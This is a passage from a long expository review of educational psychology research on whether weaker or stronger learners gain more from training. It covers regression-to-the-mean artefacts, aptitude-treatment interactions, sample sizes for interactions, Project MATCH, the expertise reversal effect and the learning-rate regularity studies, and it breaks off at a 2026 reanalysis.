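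A better method is to fit a line for each group that best predicts the post-test score from the pretest score. A slope of 0.67 means that a ten-point lead on the pretest becomes, on average, a 6.7-point lead on the post-test. If people were assigned to the groups at random, regression to the mean flattens both lines equally. A flatter line in the trained group then means that training helped people who started lower more, and the difference between the slopes is b3, the interaction in the standard equation.

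Smoleń and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for comparing gains across groups instead of post-test scores. This choice doesn't affect the difference between two slopes on pretest score, because subtracting the pretest lowers each slope by exactly 1. Slopes of 0.40 and 0.67, for example, become −0.60 and −0.33, which still differ by 0.27. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* works through the same equivalence for patients' recovery scores.

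The criticism is right for correlations. Suppose a ten-point lead on the pretest shrinks to eight points by the final test in both the trained and control groups, so training helps weak and strong starters equally on average. Suppose training also helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to their pretest scores, which spreads out the trained group's final scores. The correlation between pretest and gain could then be −0.32 in the control group and −0.18 in the trained group. A researcher comparing the two correlations would wrongly conclude that training had favoured the strong starters.

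### Recovering the true scores

Smoleń and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In one dataset, people with lower true baseline scores gained more, while in the other, true gains were unrelated to true baseline scores. They added random errors to both datasets and ran each method on samples of 28 to 300 people.

| Method | Estimate with real compensation | Estimate without it |
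|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −0.57 | 0 |
| Correlate pretest with gain | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| Correlate a separate baseline test with gain | −0.27 | 0 |
| Model the true scores | −0.57 | Close to 0 |

The usual method, in the second row, found compensation even when there was none. Larger samples made this worse, because the false correlation of −0.33 was not statistically significant with 28 people but was with 48 or more.

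Using a separate test for the baseline removes the false effect but also weakens the real one, so small studies will often miss it. Comparing trained and control groups can also understate the real effect. When Smoleń and colleagues treated the first set of data as a trained group and the second as a control group, the slopes differed by 0.27, when the true difference was 0.40. The difference was in the right direction but reached significance only with 300 people, far more than most training studies have.

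The most accurate method was to model people's true scores, using at least two tests of the same ability at each session. Errors on different tests are unrelated, so what the tests have in common is a better guide to true ability than a single score. The model uses this to estimate how true baseline relates to true gain. With only one test per session, it can't separate true ability from measurement error. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019) fitted a model to single scores and acknowledged that the link between baseline and change could combine regression to the mean, a real effect of baseline and ceiling effects. Testing people on three or more occasions also helps, according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (2013).

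Chance errors can also make it look as if abler learners gain more. Suppose two pupils both score 60 on a reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Pupils with larger vocabularies tend to reason better, so that pupil was probably unlucky on the test and will probably do better next time, even without teaching. A researcher who matches the two on their first scores may conclude that a large vocabulary speeds up learning. Simulations in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023) produced this false effect even in models of true scores, when those models adjusted for the first score incorrectly.

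This is a problem for the equal-start comparison described earlier if researchers create the equal start by picking people with matching scores. It is less of a problem for the Army's phonetic alphabet experiment, because nobody picked the recruits that way.

### A ceiling on the learner or on the test

Advocates of compensation often argue that strong performers have little room to improve. This can mean that they have little left to learn, or that the test is too easy to measure their further gains. Weaker learners are really catching up only in the first case.

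Suppose a spelling course raises a weak speller's score from 8 words out of 20 to 14, and a strong speller's from 18 to 20. If the course taught only those 20 words, the weak speller gained more, since the strong speller had just two left to learn. But if it taught spelling in general, the strong speller may also have learned to spell dozens of harder words that weren't on the test, so her gain of two is only a minimum. Normalised gain doesn't solve this, because rescaling the scores can't reveal learning that the test didn't measure.

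Ceilings make final scores bunch together near the top, so it helps to compare the spread of scores before and after training. Oldham's method, an old remedy for regression to the mean, does this indirectly by correlating the gain with the average of the two scores instead of with the pretest. The correlation is zero exactly when the spreads are equal. The stroke paper favors comparing the spreads directly. *Measurement of Change and the Law of Initial Values* (Jamieson, 1995) used simulations to show that a negative correlation between baseline and change does not by itself invalidate gain scores, but becomes more of a problem when the spread also shrinks.

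But the spread can narrow either because weaker learners caught up or because stronger ones hit the top of the scale. It can also widen for reasons unrelated to baseline. In the artificial data without compensation, true gains varied randomly from person to person, which widened the spread of true scores by about a fifth. Anyone using Oldham's method would have mistaken this for magnification.

The most direct check is a harder test. Failing that, researchers can make the task more difficult as people improve, or measure speed once everyone is accurate. Without such checks, strong negative correlations on easy tests are weak evidence that weaker learners gain more. In *Baseline cognitive status and adherence are associated with cognitive change*, published in August 2026, older adults took a language course. The correlation between baseline and improvement reached −0.85 for accuracy on the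 easier trials of a simple reaction test, where most people make few mistakes.

### Teaching a method, then practising it

*Training-induced compensation versus magnification of individual differences in memory performance* (Lövdén, Brehmer and colleagues, 2012) is the most informative study here. It reanalysed an experiment in which 50 children, 29 young adults and 29 older adults learned lists of 16 words. Each word came with a place in a city, such as a bakery or train station, and people had to recall the word when they saw the place.

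After a first test, instructors spent two sessions teaching everyone to form a mental image that joined the word to the place. Everyone then took a second test and practiced for three to seven sessions. During practice, the computer adjusted the study time to keep each person at about ten words out of 16, so everyone still had room to improve.

Lövdén and colleagues modelled people's true scores, which exclude the tests' measurement error. Instruction narrowed the differences between people in all three age groups. True baseline correlated −0.85 with true gain among the children and −0.90 among the older adults. The correlation for young adults was −0.99, but their scores after instruction were close to the maximum, and Lövdén and colleagues consider this group's gains from instruction impossible to interpret.

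After practice, by contrast, the spread of scores was more than twice its baseline level among children and young adults, but had hardly changed among older adults. Children who started higher also gained more from practice, with a correlation of 0.33, but adults showed no clear relation. The score is the number of words recalled divided by the logarithm of the study time, so the amount of widening depends partly on that formula.

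Lövdén and colleagues think instruction helps people make better use of abilities they already have, while long practice extends those abilities. People who already used images had little to gain from the lesson. Once everyone was using the same method, differences in memory mattered more.

The children and older adults started at about the same level, but the older adults gained more from instruction (5.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the children) and the children gained more from practice. So something besides a person's starting score must affect the gain. Lövdén and colleagues suggest that older people know more and can switch to a new strategy quickly, while children's memories change more with practice.

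The study was small for such a complex model, and it had no untrained group. Some people who did badly on the first test might have thought of using images without any lesson. The result needs to be replicated, but it fits the argument about strategies very well.

### Other studies with better controls

In 2018 Smoleń and colleagues knew of only one other training study that had modelled true scores properly. Between them, the two studies supported both compensation and magnification. Studies that used simpler safeguards are just as divided:

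- In *Cogmed Training Does Not Generalize to Real-World Benefits* (2021), 27 hearing-aid users trained their working memory. Those who scored higher on a separate memory test beforehand improved more on the trained tasks, with a correlation of 0.53. This is the opposite of compensation.
- In *Effects of cognitive and stress management training* (2023), researchers compared trained and untrained industrial workers with low and high baselines. The largest gains were among night-shift workers who had started low on tests of attention and reasoning, but in general such differences "occurred only rarely".
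- In *Foreign language learning can improve response inhibition* (2023), people with lower baseline cognition were more likely to improve at holding back a response after learning Spanish. This is compensation, though on one outcome among several.

Pahor, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Inhibitory Control in Moderating Working Memory Training Transfer*, gave 73 older adults 40 sessions of working-memory training and grouped them by how well they could ignore distractions beforehand. The low group got much better at ignoring distractions and the high group did not, which looks like compensation. But the study measured improvement from the same scores it used to form the groups, and it had no untrained group, so regression to the mean would produce this pattern too.

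After the first half of the training, there was no evidence that the two groups had gained differently on the task they had practised. The low group improved more clearly on a separate test of memory span, but much of that improvement came after training had ended, for reasons Pahor and colleagues could not explain.

Reviews of patients have the same problem. In *Prognostic factors for cognitive intervention responsiveness in Parkinson's disease*, Colucci, Berri and colleagues (2026) examined 27 publications covering 983 people with the disease. A low baseline was the most consistent predictor of a large gain, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and noted that the pattern might be a statistical artefact. Only 148 of the participants were in control groups, so most of the studies offered little way to distinguish a real effect from an artefact.

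Many researchers still treat the raw correlation between baseline and gain as evidence that weaker learners gain more. *Effects of executive function training on balance and auditory-cognitive dual-task performance*, from April 2026, lists a negative correlation between the two among the principles of compensation. But pairs of dice rolls would show the same negative correlation, with the first roll as the baseline and the change as the gain, because a low first roll is usually followed by a higher one.

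Compensation is most credible when a course teaches a method that some learners already use, because it fills a specific gap for the others. There is much less reason to expect weaker learners to gain more from practice alone, and the average of −0.42 is not a reason to expect it. They may still do so, but testing this would require large randomised studies with several tests at each session and tasks hard enough to challenge the best performers.

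## The view that the best training method depends on the learner

In the memory experiment by Lövdén and colleagues, a lesson on forming mental images narrowed the differences between people, but the practice that followed widened them again among children and young adults. Only the training changed between the two stages, not the learners. Many educational psychologists conclude that who gains more depends on the training method.

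Suppose a school could offer two courses on fractions. In one the teacher explains every step, and in the other the pupils work out the rules from puzzles.

| Course | Weak pupil's final score | Strong pupil's final score | Weak pupil's gain | Strong pupil's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | – | – |
| Explained steps | 55 | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| Puzzles | 40 | 85 | 10 | 25 |

The weak pupil gains more than the strong pupil from the explanations but less from the puzzles. A researcher who studied only one course would draw a conclusion about ability that is wrong for the other.

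But teachers mostly want to know what to give each pupil. Here the weak pupil should get the explanations and the strong pupil the puzzles. Because the better method differs between the two pupils (a crossover interaction), this advice holds whatever scale is used to measure learning.

### The search for matches

Cronbach's 1957 proposal assumed that pairs of methods like these exist, and researchers began searching for them in the 1960s. Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the results in their 1977 handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. While it was in press, Snow surveyed the newest experiments in *Research on Aptitudes* (1976). He argued that much everyday teaching relies on matching methods to learners, because a teacher who gives pupils different work assumes that each will learn more from their own assignment than from another pupil's.

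Some of the best evidence concerned personality. A researcher named Domino gave college students a questionnaire on whether they achieved more by working independently or by conforming to what was asked of them, and interviewed their instructors about how they taught. Independent students got better grades in courses that encouraged independence, and conforming students got better grades in structured ones. Because students partly choose their courses, Domino followed up in 1971 with an experiment. One instructor taught four sections of introductory psychology, two in each style, and Domino randomly assigned students of both kinds to the two styles. Each kind again did better in the matching style.

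Peterson (1976) found the same pattern in a high school. She trained one teacher to teach a two-week unit to four classes, 94 pupils in all, with a different mix of teacher structure and pupil participation in each class. She also looked at verbal ability and anxiety. Neither alone changed which style worked best, but the combination did. The class with little structure and little participation was the worst for able, anxious pupils and less able, calm pupils, but the best for able, calm pupils and less able, anxious pupils. Snow suggested that less able, calm pupils need somebody to push them, while able, anxious pupils need to know that they are doing the right thing.

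Snow reported that he and Cronbach considered it clearly established that aptitude-treatment interactions exist. But only some of the findings were replicable, few were well understood, and he thought none was ready for use in schools.

### Guidance and the advantage of ability

One pattern in the handbook has lasted better than the rest. It concerns how much of the work of learning a method leaves to the learner. When learners have to puzzle things out, organise their own study and build their own understanding, their results depend heavily on general ability. When the teaching does more of this for them, ability matters less. Snow's summary of the evidence covers twenty kinds of teaching, including these:

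| Method | Less able learners | More able learners |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, self-direction, a fast pace, heavy use of text | Do poorly | Do well |
| Simplified or divided tasks, all the essentials supplied | Do well | Uncertain |
| Simplified demonstrations and models | Do well | Do poorly |
| Diagrams, questions inserted in the text, specialised film and television | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

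Egan and Greeno (1973) found this pattern clearly when they taught college students to calculate binomial probabilities, such as the chance of getting exactly three heads in five tosses of a coin. One group learned the formula, and the other, the discovery group, had to infer it from examples. Final scores depended strongly on students' prior knowledge and mathematics test scores in the discovery group, but hardly at all in the formula group. The interaction was ordinal, with discovery a particular handicap for the weaker students.

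This is probably because a good explanation supplies what an able learner would otherwise have worked out alone. Snow had the impression that the most able students often do well enough with any method. If so, the choice of method matters mainly for other students.

The most popular idea about special abilities was that pupils with strong spatial ability should learn from pictures and pupils with strong verbal ability from text. Gustafsson tested it three times with Swedish pupils and did not find consistent support. In the first study, of 316 seventh-graders reading about the polar lights, the predicted pattern appeared, but Gustafsson attributed part of it to extra tests that had interrupted some of the lessons. The second study used the same lesson with 201 pupils, and the interactions overall were not significant. In the third, on the heart and circulation, the main interaction went against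 the prediction.

### Interactions that depend on other interactions

Porteus (1976) followed 56 students at a private high school through year-long courses in economics and educational philosophy. The same teacher taught two sections of each course, one directed by the teacher and one in which students started discussions, chose projects and asked for quizzes when they wanted them.

Domino's pattern appeared on the second economics test but had changed by the third. In philosophy, it appeared only on the first test. Peterson's pattern, which combined ability and anxiety, was strongest on the first economics test and faded later. In philosophy, it was absent at first and strongest on the final essay.

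Part of the explanation may be that the teacher couldn't let students fail. After the first test he began prompting discussion in the sections that were meant to run without him, and after the second he gave evening help in economics. A teacher can therefore change the method in response to how the learners are doing. Economics was also harder, so its students may have struggled earlier.

Cronbach had by then become much less hopeful. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975), he argued that if a method's effect depends on ability, that dependence may itself depend on anxiety, the subject, the teacher or the decade, and that nobody can know where to stop adding factors. He compared this to a hall of mirrors, and advised researchers to describe closely what happens in a particular place and treat any general finding as a working hypothesis to check again in the next place.

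The number of pupils a study needs grows quickly as it tests more factors. Comparing two methods for more and less able pupils requires four groups. Adding anxiety, subject and stage of the course, each with only two levels, raises that to 32. At 25 pupils per group, comparing one pair of methods requires 800 pupils.

But the results could also keep shifting because of chance. Snow acknowledged that the Peterson and Porteus studies both had small samples and little statistical power. In samples that small, an interaction can appear on one test and vanish on the next even if nothing has changed, so much of what Cronbach called a hall of mirrors could be noise.

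### Sixteen times the sample

Interactions need surprisingly large samples. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, showed why with some short algebra. Suppose N learners divide equally between two methods, and half of each group are weak learners and half strong. Write σ for the standard deviation of scores within each group. The average advantage of one method over the other is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

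√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the advantage among strong learners minus the advantage among weak ones. That involves four averages, each from only N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average advantage. Quadrupling a sample halves the standard error, so detecting an interaction as large as the average advantage takes four times as many people as detecting the advantage itself. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many.

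Gelman (2023), in a follow-up with the same title, explained how the multiple depends on the pattern of effects. In each case below, the average advantage is 20 points:

| Advantage for weak learners | Advantage for strong learners | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same |

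So the factor of sixteen is a default for cases where a method works for everyone and somewhat better for some. Readers of the 2018 post objected that an interaction isn't necessarily half the size of the average effect, and Gelman agreed that the assumption depends on the subject. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types by shape and size and recommends sample sizes for each.

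Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. If such a study finds a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an overestimate can reach significance. A repeat of the same experiment will probably not find a significant interaction.

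An imperfect aptitude test makes the interaction even harder to detect. Suppose the test puts one learner in five in the wrong group. In the first row of the table, the advantage would then appear to be 17 points for learners labelled weak and 23 for those labelled strong, so the interaction would appear to be 6 points instead of 10. Detecting it would take nearly three times as many people. Smith and Sechrest add that researchers lose information when they split a continuous score into "high" and "low".

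Cronbach and Snow advised having about 100 people per treatment. With two treatments and learners split into halves, the formula gives a study of that size 80% power only for interactions of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most educational effects of any kind. Most of the experiments in Snow's survey were smaller than Cronbach and Snow advised, so their null results, and many of their positive ones, are weak evidence.

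The same arithmetic also provides some evidence against this view. If a method raised half the learners' scores by 20 points and lowered the other half's by 20, the interaction would be 40 points and fairly easy to detect. Studies should have found large crossovers of this kind repeatedly, even with modest samples. They found few, which suggests that such crossovers are rare.

### A test with 1,726 patients

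Alcohol treatment provided a much larger test of matching. Researchers had run more than 30 studies on whether particular patients do better with particular treatments, and several had found promising matches. In 1989 the US government began Project MATCH to test these matches properly. According to the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism's *Patient-Treatment Matching* (1997), it was the largest clinical trial of psychotherapies up to that time.

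The trial had two separate arms, with 952 outpatients and 774 patients who had just finished inpatient or day-hospital care. Researchers assigned each patient at random to one of three treatments:

- Cognitive-behavioural therapy consisted of 12 weekly sessions in which patients practised refusing drinks and coping with urges.
- Twelve-step facilitation, also 12 sessions, introduced the methods of Alcoholics Anonymous and encouraged patients to attend its meetings.
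- Motivational enhancement therapy had only four sessions, in which patients considered what alcohol was doing to their lives and made their own plan to stop.

Therapists worked from detailed manuals, and supervisors checked a random quarter of the videotaped sessions. Before seeing the results, the researchers wrote down 16 predictions about ten patient characteristics. Two of the characteristics, cognitive impairment and conceptual level (a measure of how complex a person's thinking is), are fairly close to ability.

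The trial confirmed one prediction. *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity* (Project MATCH Research Group, 1997) reports that outpatients with few psychiatric problems had more days without alcohol after twelve-step treatment than after cognitive-behavioural therapy. Sixteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average if matching made no difference, so one success is about what chance would produce. This matching effect had disappeared three years after treatment.

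The researchers also made 17 less confident predictions about 11 other characteristics. Allen, Anton and colleagues found support for two of them in *Project MATCH secondary a priori hypotheses*, but some other interactions ran opposite to the prediction. One of the two, that angrier patients would do better with motivational therapy, has held up better than any other result in the trial. In the three-year results (Project MATCH Research Group, 1998), the angriest third of outpatients were abstinent on 76.4% of days if they had received motivational therapy and 66% if they had received either of the other treatments, a difference of about three days a month. Less angry patients did better with the other two treatments, so this looks like a crossover.

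Patients in all three treatments drank far less afterwards, going on average from 25 drinking days a month to fewer than six. Results differed little between the treatments. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the drop the treatments caused.

*Is treatment outcome improved if patients match themselves to treatment options?* notes that Project MATCH had retested nearly every match from earlier trials, so its failure is hard to blame on a poor choice of predictions. In *Are Alcoholism Treatments Effective?*, defenders of the trial replied that some of the secondary matches had large effects and that the therapist a patient saw made a difference. To explain the weak results, Allen and colleagues suggested that matching may not matter much for these patients and treatments, that the design may have limited what the trial could detect, or that the theories behind the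 predictions may have been too crude.

The second explanation has some merit. By the simple formula, comparing two treatments among the outpatients gives 80% power to detect an interaction of roughly 0.44 standard deviations, so even this trial could easily have missed a smaller one. But an interaction that small would also be of limited use to a clinic that had to test every patient to exploit it.

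Smith and Sechrest had already pointed out that some matches between treatment and patient are too obvious to need a trial. For example, breathing exercises suit people who hyperventilate better than people who grind their teeth. Such a match works because the treatment supplies what the patient specifically lacks. Broad traits, such as a patient's search for meaning, are much less useful for choosing a treatment. In education, the closest equivalent to a specific lack is missing knowledge of the subject.

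### How guidance can become a burden

In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps novices stops helping learners who know more, or even sets them back. The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s.

The theory begins with the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. A pupil new to algebra who is solving 3(x + 2) = 21 has to keep in mind the equation, the goal of getting x alone, and several possible moves, without knowing which is useful. Searching for the right move can take so much attention that the pupil solves the problem but learns nothing general from it.

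Long-term memory can relieve this. After solving many such problems, a pupil stores the whole procedure as one familiar pattern, which psychologists call a schema. Working memory then has to hold one item instead of five or six, and the pupil sees at once that the next step is to divide by 3.

A worked example is a problem with its solution written out, here x + 2 = 7 and then x = 5. It replaces the schema a novice lacks, so the novice doesn't have to search for a solution. An experienced pupil already has the schema. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of the paper of that name, explains that experts still have to process the redundant information, which takes up working memory. They may also have to reconcile the printed steps with their own method. The theory concerns human memory, and a later section considers whether AI models show a similar reversal.

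Researchers had seen such reversals well before 1980. In two experiments that Snow describes, Salomon (1974) had people look at complex paintings and list the details they noticed. One group watched a film that zoomed in on one detail after another, which was in effect a worked example of the task. Another group only practised noticing and listing details. The film helped people who had noticed little on the first test, but it disrupted those who were already skilled, who did better with practice alone. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because the practice group provides a comparison.

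Able people who had seen the film also appeared to search in a more organised way, following the film's method but listing fewer details. Salomon's explanation was that the film interfered with their own method, which already worked.

Mayer (1975) tried something similar with computer programming, teaching undergraduates from very short booklets. Some included a diagram that represented the computer in familiar terms, and others gave only rules and examples. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the diagram helped on average, and there was no interaction.

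In the second experiment, Mayer split 40 students at a score of 560 on the mathematics SAT, the American college entrance test. Lower scorers made fewer errors with the diagram, and higher scorers made fewer without it. This pattern held on practice exercises and on new kinds of problems, although the difference on the new problems was not significant. In a third experiment, with 56 students, the same pattern appeared among those who practised writing programs. Among those who practised interpreting programs, lower and higher scorers alike did better with the booklet that had no diagram.

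Mayer concluded that the stronger students already had their own models and that the diagram interfered with them. That may be right, but with 40 students the formula gives 80% power only for an interaction of about 1.8 standard deviations. The result deserves attention mainly because the third experiment partly repeated it and other researchers later found reversals with other material.

### Evidence from sixty studies

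Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) averaged results from later research, combining 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Novices learned more with high support than with low support, by an average of d = 0.505, or about half a standard deviation. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average novice with high support did better than about 69% of novices with low support. Learners who already knew the subject learned more with low support.

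This evidence is much better than that from the early experiments. The result doesn't depend on any single study, and it went in the direction predicted by a theory of what the guidance is supposed to do. The evidence also comes from comparing methods within each group of learners, so it avoids the spurious correlations between first scores and gains that undermine much of the research on compensation.

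The reason for the reversal is less certain than the reversal itself. Cognitive load theory attributes it to wasted attention, whereas Salomon and Mayer thought that guidance interferes with learners' own methods. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, describes a third possibility, based on motivation. Help makes novices feel competent, but it can make experts feel less independent, and they may resent the lesson and stop trying.

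These explanations lead to different advice. If guidance wastes experienced learners' attention, a course can keep it as long as they can skip it. If it interferes with the methods they already use, it would be better to let them start with those and show them the official method only when theirs fail. If they mainly object to being told what to do, giving them a choice might be enough, even if many then choose to read the guidance.

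It is also unclear whether the aptitude that matters is knowledge or general ability. Mayer used a general mathematics test, but in several related experiments by Mayer, Greeno and their colleagues, the interactions appeared with short tests of the specific topic and not with students' SAT scores, which favours knowledge. Snow was cautious about this because the tests were probably correlated with each other and could all reflect a common ability. The distinction matters in practice because a teacher can supply missing knowledge in an afternoon and then change the method, but can't remove a difference in general ability that quickly.

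*Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance (2012)* describes more experienced technical trainees who learned less than expected from otherwise very effective instruction. Such results support withdrawing guidance as learners improve rather than sorting people permanently into two classes.

Time also complicates the choice of method. The early experiments lasted minutes, while school courses last months, and the method that works best today may prepare students poorly for next term. Mayer, Greeno and their colleagues found that teaching a formula helped weaker students perform well but did not give them the general understanding they would need later. Snow also recalls a 1949 arithmetic study by Brownell and Moser in which some third-graders seemed unable to benefit from meaningful explanations, apparently because they had previously been taught by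 rote.

Edgerton's study of weather observers (1956) suggests that the order of teaching may matter too. Everyone took the same 14-week course, but some learned the theory first and others the practical techniques. Starting with theory helped trainees with low numerical ability on questions about how to do things, while starting with techniques helped those with low reasoning ability on questions about why. Snow took this to mean that learners may eventually need both kinds of teaching, and should begin with the one that avoids their weakness.

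### Which method, and who gains

It would be easy to take the figure of 0.505 as evidence that novices gain more from training. It compares novices who had a lot of support with novices who had little. The learners who knew more don't enter into it. Suppose a course produces these gains, in points:

| Learner | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 12 | 5 |
| Knowledgeable | 18 | 24 |

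This is a complete reversal, with guidance better for the novice and worse for the knowledgeable learner, yet the knowledgeable learner gains more points from either version. If the second row were 6 and 9, the reversal would remain, but the novice would gain more than the knowledgeable learner from the guided course, and also when each had the better method. Most experiments on guidance can't distinguish these cases, because they include no untrained learners.

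The effect is a reason to be careful with studies of a single course. A course written for beginners may make weaker learners appear to gain more, because its explanations waste stronger learners' time. A course that leaves learners to work things out for themselves may produce the opposite result with the same people.

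## The view that learners differ in starting point more than in rate of learning

One pupil can finish an algebra course with an A and another with a C even if both learn the same amount from each exercise. The A student may have known more algebra on the first day or done more of the exercises, so their teacher can't conclude from the grades alone that the A student learns faster.

Some researchers think learners usually differ more in where they start than in how fast they learn. In the 1970s the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that most students learn at very similar rates when conditions are favourable, but a later report from the US National Academy of Sciences said that high-ability students learn more rapidly. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) wrote in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* that neither Bloom nor the report offered evidence. They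 had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast, but concluded that students in the same course learn at nearly the same rate.

### A straight line for each student

Koedinger and colleagues used records of 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, drawn from 27 datasets from tutoring software, online courses and educational games. The datasets cover mathematics, science and languages from late primary school to college. The software gave immediate feedback, offered hints, and usually made students see or enter the right answer before moving on.

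The analysis divides each course into small skills. For example, a student can work out 2 × 8 − 30 by going from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first. The two problems may therefore exercise different skills. For each dataset, the researchers chose the division into skills that best predicted students' answers. An answer counted as correct only if the student got it right on the first try without a hint.

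They then fitted a straight line, in log-odds, to each student's progress:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (θ + θi + βk) + (δ + δi + γk) × T

Here p is the chance that student i answers a question on skill k correctly, and T is the number of times the student has already practised that skill. The first bracket is the starting level and the second is the learning rate, or the gain in log-odds per attempt. Each has three parts:

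- θ and δ are the averages for the whole dataset.
- θi and δi are the amounts by which student i differs from those averages.
- βk and γk are the amounts by which skill k differs from them, since some skills are easier or quicker to learn.

If δi were zero for everyone, the students' lines would be parallel, and each attempt would add the same amount to everyone's log-odds. All students would then learn at the same rate, regardless of ability.

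None of this evidence includes an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from lessons elsewhere. But the number of attempts predicted students' answers better than elapsed time did in 19 of the 20 datasets where Koedinger and colleagues could compare the two.

### Ten attempts behind, or one

The typical student started at about 65% correct, even after lectures or reading, and needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80%. Students varied much more in where they started than in how fast they improved:

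| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 55% | 66% | 75% |
| Attempts needed to reach 80%, by starting knowledge | 13.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Attempts needed to reach 80%, by learning rate | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The second row assumes that everyone learns at the average rate, and the third that everyone starts at the average level. In log-odds, 55% accuracy is about 0.2 and 80% is 1.39, so at the average gain of 0.09 per attempt, the weaker starter needs about 13 attempts to get from 55% to 80%. When both start at the average level, a slow learner needs only one more attempt than a fast one.

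In The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, Koedinger says that students start and finish in different places but make progress "at the same rates". The rates are the same only when measured in log-odds. If each attempt added 0.1 log-odds, ten attempts would take one student from 55% to 77% and another from 75% to 89%, so the student who started lower would gain more percentage points.

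The choice of 80% as the target also makes differences in rate look small. Suppose a slow learner gains 0.08 log-odds per attempt and a fast one 0.10, which is roughly the published gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Starting from 65%, they reach 80% after about ten and eight attempts. At the same rates, they would reach 95% after about 29 and 23. The fast learner's lead grows from about two attempts to six as the target rises, whereas a better start saves about ten attempts at any target.

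Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, disputes that the rates are similar at all. Skycak, who has taught an accelerated mathematics programme, notes that accuracy rose by 2.56 points per attempt for students at the 75th percentile of learning rate and by 1.70 at the 25th, which is 1.5 times as fast. Skycak says the ratio is 2 in log-odds. One can get that figure by assuming that the slow learners started at 55% and the fast ones at 75%, but Koedinger and colleagues calculated both rates from the same average start, so the ratio should stay near 1.5. Their other figures imply a ratio closer to 1.2. (Each published number is a separate median across the datasets, so they don't have to agree.)

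To check that their method could detect differences in learning rate, Koedinger and colleagues created artificial data in which students' rates differed a lot, and the model recovered the differences. It also found differences in the real data, where the spread of learning rates was about seven times as wide between skills as between students. They got similar estimates of students' rates from easy and hard skills, so the results don't seem to come from able students running out of things to learn.

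### Why rates might be similar

The finding is puzzling because students who have had more chances to learn should also have more general background knowledge, which should help them learn new things. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students can reach the same skill by different routes. For example, a student who understands negative numbers can use them to follow an algebra example, while another can follow the same one using a number line. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) describes this explanation as still untested.

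Students' learning rates varied more in the language datasets than in mathematics or science. English speakers say "the Atlantic" but not "the Lake Superior", and learners can't work out why by reasoning. If they can only memorise such usage, those with better memories should learn faster, which would explain why language was an exception.

The Army's phonetic alphabet was this kind of material, and high-aptitude recruits learned it much faster. The Army also compared recruits from near the top and bottom of its entrance test, while Koedinger and colleagues compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of students taking the same course, who had usually met the same entry requirements. This narrower range would make differences in learning rate look smaller even if ability had the same effect in both comparisons.

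### Repeating the analysis

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to over 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. The data covered six topics in geometry and came from ordinary school use in 2022–23. Again, students varied widely in starting level and much less in rate. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate ranged from about 4% of the average rate in the most uniform topic to a non-negligible 26% in the least uniform.

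The model gave surprisingly imprecise estimates of the average starting level, and Simpson and colleagues warned that researchers should evaluate it further before fully accepting its results.

Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, used data from 7,161 students on their company's study app, in which a language model writes the exercises. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of starting knowledge needed 12.2 and 2.8 attempts to reach 80%. Students at the same percentiles of learning rate needed 8.3 and 7.0, very close to the figures in the original study.

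These studies mostly compare students by their performance in the course itself. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a separate aptitude affects the rate of learning. The middle half of its college chemistry students started between 54% and 69% correct, but students learned at similar rates whatever their mathematics preparation.

Research on implicit learning, in which people improve without consciously working out what to do, also gives this view some support. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) repeatedly measured people's rates of learning movement sequences in four experiments. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently better at it than others. People did differ reliably in working memory and processing speed. This fits the earlier result that people with high working-memory capacity gained no extra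 advantage from training in visual search.

### How long students practise

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the finding in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets, closely reproduced the original results, and then changed which attempts went into the model.

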